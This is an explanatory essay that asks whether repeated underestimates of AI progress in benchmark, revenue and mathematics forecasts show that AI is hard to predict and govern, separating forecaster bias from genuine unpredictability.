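# Surprise at AI progress as evidence that AI is hard to anticipate and govern

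## What does surprise at AI progress have to do with governing AI?

AI governance is the effort to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence, through laws, company policies and safety research. Much of that effort relies on forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do and by when, ideally with a probability attached. Many of these forecasts have been wrong, and most of the recent wrong ones predicted slower progress than occurred. People usually conclude that powerful AI may come sooner than they had thought. Some also conclude that nobody can foresee AI progress well enough to plan around it, and that this is itself a danger.

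AI researchers greatly underestimated progress in mathematics. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, by AI Impacts, surveyed people who had published at leading AI venues. In December 2024, they were asked when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The median answer was about 2054 (Todd, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The company had written its results in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof line by line (Computational Complexity, *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, 2026). Ten weeks later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and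 the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checkers the next day (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026).

So the median researcher was off by about 28 years, and the estimate had not been moving in the right direction. In the 2023 survey, it was 27 years, or about 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*.

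Surveys of this sort are weak evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that respondents may be unusually optimistic about their field, and that answers change with the wording of the question. Wording made a large difference in the 2023 wave, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. When the question was about fully automating every occupation, which sounds like much the same thing, the 50% date was 2116. Optimism would push dates earlier, so it cannot explain a date that was decades too late.

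Surprise also depends on how unlikely a forecaster had thought the event was, which a median date alone does not show. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%, so for him 2026 was a surprise. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 17 people answered a stricter question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), which required the system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Their combined forecast had a median of December 2035 but gave a 26.5% chance of a date before 2030, so an early solution would have been unlikely but not astonishing to this small group.

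### How forecasts go wrong

Forecasters judge one another partly by calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them occur. But anyone can be well calibrated by giving ranges too wide to be useful for planning. Planners want to know how predictable the subject is, meaning how narrow a forecast can be while still being right as often as it claims.

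Bias is forecast error that keeps the same direction, such as always expecting progress too late. A clock that is always ten minutes slow has bias, and its owner can correct for it by adding ten minutes. Spread is error that varies from case to case and remains after the bias is corrected. If the clock were wrong by a different amount each day, no fixed correction would make it accurate.

Much of the evidence about AI forecasts comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score models. Forecasts of benchmark scores are useful evidence because a score on a known date leaves little doubt about whether the forecast was right. Some of the best-known predictions come from superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly about world events.

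A person who learns that a forecast missed should shift probability towards whichever explanation made the miss more likely. Suppose someone thinks fast and slow progress equally likely, then sees a result that is four times as likely if progress is fast. The odds move from 1:1 to 4:1, so fast progress now gets 80%. A result that both explanations predict equally well leaves the odds unchanged. A single forecast that gave too late a date is therefore weak evidence about whether progress is predictable, because one would expect such a miss if progress were fast and steady, and also if it were erratic.

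### An earlier date or a wider range

Suppose a forecaster names the years by which a powerful form of AI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The forecaster then learns that AI progressed faster than several past predictions said it would. The numbers below are invented.

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Earlier date, same width | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
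| Same middle date, wider range | 2030 | 2045 | 2060 |

Either change can happen without the other. They are easy to confuse because both bring the early end of the range forward to 2030, and anyone who worries only about an early arrival will treat them alike. But they require different plans from someone writing a law or funding a laboratory. If the whole range has moved, the old plan may still work, but it has to start five years sooner. If the range has widened, safeguards have to be ready by 2030 but may not be needed until 2060, so a law that expires after ten years or a research grant with a fixed term could easily end before the event happens.

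A surprise can even narrow the range of dates that forecasters consider likely. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) responds to an estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, largely because of AI's own contribution. It calls an AI-driven acceleration of that size "very unexpected". The group forecasts when there will be a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a 50% chance of this before 2029. By November every member thought it would probably happen during 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

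### The argument in five steps

The case that surprise makes AI harder to govern, and so more dangerous, needs more than an earlier date. It runs as follows.

1. **Forecasts of AI progress have missed repeatedly.** This would fail if people had remembered the spectacular misses and forgotten the dull successes. There are some successes. Most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd counts them right.

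2. **The misses show low predictability, and not only fast progress.** If nearly all the errors lean the same way, they may be bias, and a forecaster who corrects for it could make narrow predictions that come true. Todd reports something like this: he traced his slow forecasts to two mistakes, corrected both by the end of 2025, and did better afterwards.

3. **Laws, company policies and research plans need foresight.** They take time to prepare, and many depend on a milestone, a defined level of capability that serves as a marker. Informal plans do too. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago sceptical computer scientists would name AI solving Millennium problems as one of the signs that it was time to panic. Foresight matters less wherever officials can write a rule that responds to what a model does under test, whatever the year, and can put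 it into effect fast enough.

4. **Poor foresight raises the probability of catastrophe**, meaning harm on the scale of human extinction, permanent loss of human control or mass death. The weak point here is that ignorance affects everyone. Investors who cannot tell what a larger model will be worth may decline to pay for it, and a wider range of dates adds late arrivals as well as early ones.

5. **So precaution is warranted**: people should act against the possible harm before anyone has proven it. Even with everything above granted, this does not follow if the precautions carry comparable dangers of their own, or if some other policy copes with ignorance better than restraint does.

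A chain of claims like this is less likely to be true than any single claim in it. Someone who gives each of the first four claims an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give all four together about a 41% chance. This doesn't count against precaution itself, because someone who thought AI progress was perfectly predictable, and predicted something terrible for 2029, would have good reason to want strict rules.

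### Where the argument came from

The first half of the argument appears in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), written at Anthropic. The paper observes that a model's average error on its training data falls smoothly as developers add data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), following formulas called scaling laws, while specific abilities can appear abruptly. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the version with 175 billion got 80% right. The paper compares this to weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average.

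They also tested language models on a task nobody had built them for, predicting which criminal defendants would reoffend. The largest model reached 63% accuracy, close to the 66% of COMPAS, an existing risk-scoring tool, and showed similar or worse racial bias. The model had gained, without warning, an ability that many people consider harmful in itself.

Their paper links surprise to companies' incentives. Average performance improves smoothly, so a company can calculate roughly what it will get for its money, which encourages it to build larger models. But particular abilities can change abruptly, which makes it hard to know what those models will do once released. Companies therefore invest in larger models before they understand what the models can do. This mechanism is real but too narrow to support the full argument. The uncertainty is about what a model of a given size can do, and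 hardly at all about when AI will reach some milestone. The paper discusses harms such as toxic text, disinformation and biased decisions, which fall far short of catastrophe. Its remedies include more computing power for academic and government researchers, so that people outside the companies can study large models.

A call for restraint came a year later. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that gathered more than 27,000 signatures within seven weeks, described AI systems that no one, "not even their creators", could "understand, predict, or reliably control". Its signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted developers to build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable, and to require more confidence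 when the potential effects were larger. Under that rule, unpredictability counts directly against building a system, because it makes it harder for developers to reach the confidence they need before going ahead.

In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made a version of this argument about regulation. It describes an "unexpected capabilities problem", in which dangerous abilities can arise without anyone predicting or detecting them, both during development and after release. Nobody can test a general-purpose model on every possible task, and users keep finding ways to get more out of it, in one case by asking it to reason step by step. Rules that cover only known risky settings, such as law enforcement, will therefore miss some of the danger. The paper recommends testing before release and monitoring afterwards, and says regulators should assume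 that the next generation of leading models could be dangerous. It also warns against overregulation. The main text covers the lesson that we don't know which abilities will appear, while a footnote cites forecasters' misses on benchmarks for the simpler lesson that progress may be faster than many expect.

In *AI governance challenges part 1*, a later restatement, the European think tank CFG concludes that governments should not rely on capability tests alone. One lie in a hundred tests is enough to show that a model can lie, but if it never lies, researchers know only that it did not lie in those hundred situations.

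By about 2024 the idea had reached teaching material. *Risk Amplifiers*, part of an online AI safety textbook from the French Center for AI Safety, lists unpredictability among the factors that make AI more dangerous, alongside race dynamics and the opacity of the models. Elsewhere it uses poor predictability to argue for slow, heavily tested releases. Its examples of unpredictability are all underestimates of progress. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had expected anything like a human mind to be hundreds of years away, and superforecasters and machine learning experts had predicted benchmark scores that were too low and milestone dates that were too late. These examples are good evidence that forecasts are biased toward slow progress, but it is much less clear that they show forecast errors vary widely.

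The strongest wording is in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the dangers of superhuman AI. The page notes that in 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard could warn the United States about nuclear weapons but could not say that the first would be ready in six years. It argues that nobody may well know when dangerous AI is coming until it is too late for the international community to act, so people must act while still uncertain. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%.

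The companion site describes estimates of when the first truly general AI will arrive as "varying wildly" and cites Metaculus as proof that the timing is unknowable. The Metaculus community's forecast was 2049 in 2021, 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. But both revisions moved the date earlier, by twelve years and then by four, which is also roughly what we would expect if forecasters were catching up with a trend they had underestimated.

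## How far have forecasts of AI progress missed?

Nobody can yet score a forecast of when general AI will arrive, but benchmark forecasts can be checked much sooner. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, began paying for such forecasts. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June 2022, and by the same date in each of the next three years. One benchmark was MATH, a set of free-response problems from mathematics competitions. Another was MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level.

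The best model solved 6.9% of the MATH problems when the contest began. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the result was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and a model reached 67.5%. Both results fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence ranges. Their forecast for a video recognition test was close. They were too optimistic about the last benchmark, which measures how well a model recognises images altered to fool it. They expected 70.4%, and the best system scored 66.6%. The MATH miss looks worse because the record result happened to come out on the day the question closed.

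Some forecasters did much better the following year. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) scored the forecasts he had published in advance for June 2023, along with the combined forecast on Metaculus. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his range and the MMLU result at the 66th, so neither surprised him. He judged that Metaculus had done slightly better than he had. The Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their range. Steinhardt pointed out that all of this rests on two questions.

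In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay or folding laundry. About seven years later, Alexander checked their answers in *Through a Glass Darkly*. Progress had been faster than the median forecast on six milestones and slower on six. Only one outcome fell outside the researchers' 90% range. They had been confident that AI would beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by then, but it hadn't.

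Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording, and this time the forecasts were badly off. Nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast, and none came on time or late. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so early. Some had happened before the survey: an AI beat a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, yet the researchers expected that milestone in 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and met five more milestones, which the researchers had placed between four and ten years away, so the errors were probably not just a result of researchers taking questions about past achievements for trick questions. Alexander admits that deciding when AI first achieved something is subjective, but the errors are large enough that some disagreement about dates would not erase them.

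The researchers' forecasts for mathematics were especially unstable. In 2016, their median date for AI proving theorems good enough for a top journal was 2066. By 2022 it was 2037. In the 2023 survey it moved later, to 22 years away, or about 2045, VentureBeat reported, even though the dates for 21 of 32 tasks moved earlier that year.

Alexander cites an analysis by the forecaster Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. Grilo compared the site's forecasts with a crude formula based on how often similar events had happened before. Metaculus beat the formula by 1.25 points on questions overall and by 0.88 on those about AI. AI may be harder to forecast than other subjects, or the site's AI questions may have been harder.

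### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They forecast events over the next few years and catastrophes later in the century, and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probability each group gave to AI doing as well as it did. The results include QuALITY, a reading comprehension test, and the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025.

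| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Events with a 10% chance do happen, and these four aren't independent, since one better general-purpose model can raise several scores together. But all four forecasts missed in the same direction, and the people with the best forecasting records did worse on every one. Steinhardt had noticed a problem with the forecasts before any of these questions resolved. In the tournament's opening stage, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%, even though Google's Minerva model had just reached 50%. They apparently hadn't noticed Minerva's result, and they raised their forecasts later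 in the tournament.

The same participants made the opposite mistake on climate technology, where they overestimated progress. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would remove directly from the air that year was 0.32 million tonnes, and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

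The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat a formula that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy substantially. Forecasters' accuracy had no clear relation to how likely they thought human extinction was.

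Some of the tournament's questions remain open until 2030. For example, participants forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Forecasts for 2025

The tournament's participants made their forecasts before ChatGPT came out, which might excuse their errors. The AI Digest, a website and newsletter, collected forecasts much closer to the date being forecast. Its survey about the end of 2025 was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, when many people were arguing about whether AI progress had stalled, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025). Most of the 421 respondents had some experience in AI, though usually five years or less, and half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. As a group,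 they expected much faster progress than the 2022 participants had.

Their median forecasts for five benchmarks appear below, with results from the research group Epoch AI. On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and a strong human solution scores 1, so a model can score above 1 by beating that solution.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
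|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real faults in Python software | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking-contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |

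Two of these medians were almost exactly right. The FrontierMath median is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI announced o3, which scored 24%, midway through the survey. Late respondents had to predict a rise from 24% to 40%, while the earliest had started from 2%. Respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench and clearly underestimated it on Cybench. Some had expected companies to avoid publishing high Cybench scores because such scores might suggest that their models were dangerous.

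Respondents also predicted OpenAI's own ratings of the risks from its models, which had four levels (low, medium, high and critical). The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium during 2025, and a 65% chance of the same rise in the rating for models acting autonomously. Both ratings rose. The median respondent gave only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, but it did. A model could be rated high if it could help an expert develop a new kind of threat, or give meaningful help to someone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course. Many respondents doubted that models would manage anything truly novel, and they underestimated how much models could help a beginner. This was a mild miss, since a 30% event should happen nearly one time in three.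 Because OpenAI sets these ratings itself, respondents also had to predict the company's judgement, not just its models' abilities. The median respondent gave a 40% chance that the rating for persuasion would rise from medium to high, but OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025.

The largest error was in revenue. Respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve) of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. They had started from an outdated figure of $4.7 billion, while revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI calculates that a forecast of threefold growth from the correct figure would have given about $19 billion, which is still far too low. Revenue grew 4.8 times in a year.

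But they overestimated public concern about technology. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, made similar errors. She reported on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath. Yet she underestimated revenue, predicting about $17 billion. This is odd, because one would expect someone who overestimates what models can do to overestimate what people will pay for them.

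### Forecasts for 2026

Since mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has run a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in the industry and superforecasters. Several of the panel's forecasts proved wrong within months.

In late 2025, the panel predicted the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure of 33% just after the survey closed on 20 December, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%. The benchmark's problems change over time, which may explain some of the difference between the two scores.

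One reason to discount the jump is that the test set held only 15 hard problems, according to a reader's comment on the institute's post. Before GPT-5.2, the top four models had each solved one problem, and between them they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five. On a set that small, solving two or three more problems can make a forecast look badly wrong. The panel's members also disagreed a good deal, and the quarter of superforecasters with the highest forecasts had predicted at least 60% by 2030.

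The panel also underestimated progress on FrontierMath. Todd, who joined in August 2025 and was more bullish than most of the panel, predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the benchmark's hardest tier. The error was smaller for everyday use of AI. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and Todd gives the actual figure as 5.7%.

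One survey's forecast was nearly overtaken before the survey closed. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panellists predicted the longest time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, here 80%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes these measurements for software tasks. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of December, the median superforecaster 3.5, and the median member of the public 3.

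On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported that this already exceeded the public's forecast for the year and was within half an hour of the other groups' forecasts. Todd had forecast 6 hours, and in October he thought that was on track.

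The panel thought rapid progress in mathematics was more likely than the surveys of AI researchers did. Its median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2030, according to Aigazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*. The Navier–Stokes solution arrived in September 2026, so the panel's forecast was a miss, but a much smaller one than the surveys' median date in the 2050s.

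Panellists revised their longer-range views only modestly. They rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where electricity scores 8 and agriculture 9. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. In the spring, the median expert still expected most of the panel to agree in 2050 that artificial general intelligence exists, assuming that such agreement came this century.

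In January, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon would rise from just under five hours to 24 by the end of 2026. By early March she thought this was clearly too low. In November, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR had added much longer tasks to its tests by then, so the new figures aren't exactly comparable with Cotra's January forecast.

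Cotra's other forecasts look closer. She predicted that the best model's score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, would rise from 154 in January to 169 by December. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra later took the lead with 166. Cotra also predicted $110 billion in combined annualised revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Todd's figure for OpenAI and Anthropic alone was $100 billion by July, so her forecast was probably too low, though much closer than her forecast for 2025.

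Cotra had also named ten concrete tasks that AI might manage by the end of 2026, giving five about an 80% chance and five about 20%. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she scored them as of 13 August. Models had beaten a Pokémon game and solved every problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad, both of which were on the likely list. She also judged that AI had met the spirit of an unlikely task, producing mathematics fit for a top journal, though she doubted that it could write up the paper unaided.

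AI was still far from able to plan a wedding for 100 guests. She could not find a documented case of AI organising even a child's birthday party from start to finish, though she had rated this as likely. Overall, she thought AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. She noted that the list probably makes AI look more capable than it is, because she had picked tasks that are easy to specify. She also relied heavily on two AI models for the scoring.

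### Did anyone expect too much?

In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts of AI progress that several groups had made over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that reading their six-month predictions as six to 18 months would have worked well, though this is a rule of thumb and much less precise than a tournament score.

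Some bold predictions also came true. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the breakthroughs in mathematics that followed, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy".

AI companies' revenue grew faster than nearly everyone expected. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed that by July. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may be too high. The main exception to the general pattern is AI's effect on the wider economy, which most forecasters correctly expected to be small by now.

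Longer lists of predictions have mixed records. The annual State of AI Report, which investors produce, graded 69 of its forecasts from 2018 to 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. These totals are hard to interpret without knowing how likely each forecast had seemed. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* counts three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track and one, that freely available models would fade, as clearly wrong. The other four were still undecided in mid-2026.

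*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, provides the most detailed record of a very bullish forecast. It contains dozens of checkable predictions, and in it AI takes over all coding at the leading company and reaches superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a development that takes ten months in the scenario would take about fifteen. They raised the figure to about 75% in July, as more data came in. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put it at 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

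The average combines errors in both directions. The scenario predicted that models would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best scored 74.5%. It predicted that a leading company would be worth $500 billion by June 2025, a valuation OpenAI reached in October. It also overestimated how much AI was speeding up research. But OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The revenue gap had widened by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year and the scenario had predicted $38 billion for the largest company.

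Progress on time horizons ran at 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group first published, but that graph contained a mistake. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of the curve the group's model should have produced. The group is grading its own work, though it reports the mistake and both results. Todd notes that the scenario showed the course of events the group thought most likely, which came earlier than its median forecast.

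*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that in the first quarter of 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for a system that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, his median was November 2027.

In November, METR's estimate of the pace of progress at Anthropic surprised even Lifland and colleagues, who took it to mean that AI was speeding up AI progress by about 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%, even in the most aggressive version of their model. By this measure, progress was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The size of the miss is uncertain, because METR had considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible for the total acceleration at Anthropic.

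### Errors by type of question

The table lists the clearest cases. The sizes of the misses can't be compared between rows because some forecasters predicted a score or a date and others gave a probability.

| Type | Question and forecasters | Forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | MATH score by June 2022, Hypermind | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too slow, by 38 points |
| Benchmark | Four percentage-scored benchmarks for the end of 2025, AI Digest | 40% to 88% | 40.7% to 82% | From 7 points too fast to 20 points too slow |
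| Benchmark | LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, expert panel | 14% | At least 33% by December 2025 | Too slow, by at least 19 points |
| Benchmark | 80% time horizon by the end of 2026, expert panel | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May | Nearly reached seven months early |
| Real-world effect | Revenue of three AI companies at the end of 2025, AI Digest | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low, by a factor of 1.9 |
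| Real-world effect | Americans naming technology as the top problem in 2025, AI Digest | 2% | 0.6% | Too high, by a factor of 3 |
| Real-world effect | Output and employment by late 2026, most forecasters | Little effect | Little effect | None |
| Risk level | OpenAI's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear rating rising to high in 2025, AI Digest | 30% chance | It rose | Too low, mildly |
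| Risk level | OpenAI's cybersecurity and autonomy ratings rising to medium in 2025, AI Digest | 60% and 65% chance | Both rose | Right side of even |
| Date of a breakthrough | Olympiad gold standard as early as 2025, 2022 tournament | 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | July 2025 | Too slow, a large surprise |
| Date of a breakthrough | AI solving a famous open mathematics problem, AI researchers in 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 | Too slow, by about 28 years |

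## Do the misses show that AI progress is unpredictable, or that forecasters were too slow?

Statisticians often score a set of forecasts by squaring each error and averaging the squares. Squaring stops early and late errors from cancelling, and it makes one error of ten years count for more than ten errors of one year. This average, the mean squared error, always splits exactly into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

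The bias is the average error, counting forecasts that were too late as positive and those that were too early as negative. The variance, a measure of spread, is the average squared distance between each error and the bias.

Suppose Ana and Ben each predict when AI will reach four milestones.

| | Errors in years | Bias | Bias² | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4, 5, 4, 5 | 4.5 | 20.25 | 0.25 | 20.5 |
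| Ben | −6, 6, −3, 3 | 0 | 0 | 22.5 | 22.5 |

Their total errors are close, but only Ana can easily correct hers. If her habit stays the same and she names dates four and a half years earlier, she will be within six months every time. Any fixed correction would increase Ben's total error. Without new information, the best he can do is widen his ranges.

Ana can't be sure from four forecasts that she tends to forecast too late, though. Someone whose errors were equally likely to be early or late would still have a one in sixteen chance of being late all four times.

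Forecasting errors are usually a mixture of consistent bias and unpredictable scatter. The AI Digest survey about the end of 2025 included four benchmarks with percentage scores. AI beat the median forecast by 0.7 points on FrontierMath, 12.6 on OSWorld and 20 on Cybench, and fell short by 7.1 on SWE-bench Verified. The forecasts were about 6.6 points too low on average, but this bias accounts for only 28% of the mean squared error. Adding 6.6 points to every forecast would still have left a typical miss of about 10 points. Four benchmarks in one year are a tiny sample, and these respondents followed AI closely. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, all four AI results came in faster than expected.

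### Mistakes that forecasters could fix

Most recent forecasts that were wrong about what AI can do predicted progress that was too slow, which is the main reason to suspect bias. There is also some evidence that forecasters would have done better by simply extending the current trend. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no sign that even the participants' combined forecast beat a formula that did this. If progress were erratic, such a formula should do badly.

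That result covers all 38 questions, though, and many had nothing to do with AI. The institute explains that simple formulas did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The reasons people gave in the AI Digest survey are more informative. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations from respondents and found that some had based their Cybench forecasts on how hard the benchmark seemed instead of extending the existing trend.

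Todd blames his slow forecasts on two mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last or progress would return to its old rate. Many of his forecasts were about halfway between the two rates, but the faster trend held.

His other mistake was about the shape of benchmark scores. A typical score rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears 100%, even when the underlying ability improves at a steady rate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe this with a formula:

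score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores climb. The function σ turns any number into a percentage along an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

On this curve, equal improvements in capability multiply the odds of a correct answer by equal amounts. A rise from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds, from 1:49 to 1:24. So does a rise from 10% to 20%, while a rise from 10% to 12% multiplies them by only about 1.2. Someone who sees a score go from 2% to 4% may expect it to reach 6% next, but if the odds keep doubling, the score goes to 8%, 14%, 25%, 40%, 57% and then 72%. Forecasters who extrapolate in a straight line will therefore be too slow on every hard new benchmark, an error they can avoid if they know about the curve.

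Todd did better after correcting these mistakes, but he is grading a small number of his own forecasts over less than a year. The two mistakes also don't fully explain his worst miss, his 7% chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and finding something new, and benchmark scores would not have shown him that the gap was smaller.

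### Trends that broke

Forecasting halfway between the old and new trends may not have been a mistake. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, when growth in the best score on its combined index became 90% faster. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. If the index's old rate is 1, its new rate is 1.9. A forecaster who thinks the two rates are equally likely to continue minimizes expected squared error by predicting 1.45. That forecast will be off by 0.45 whichever rate holds.

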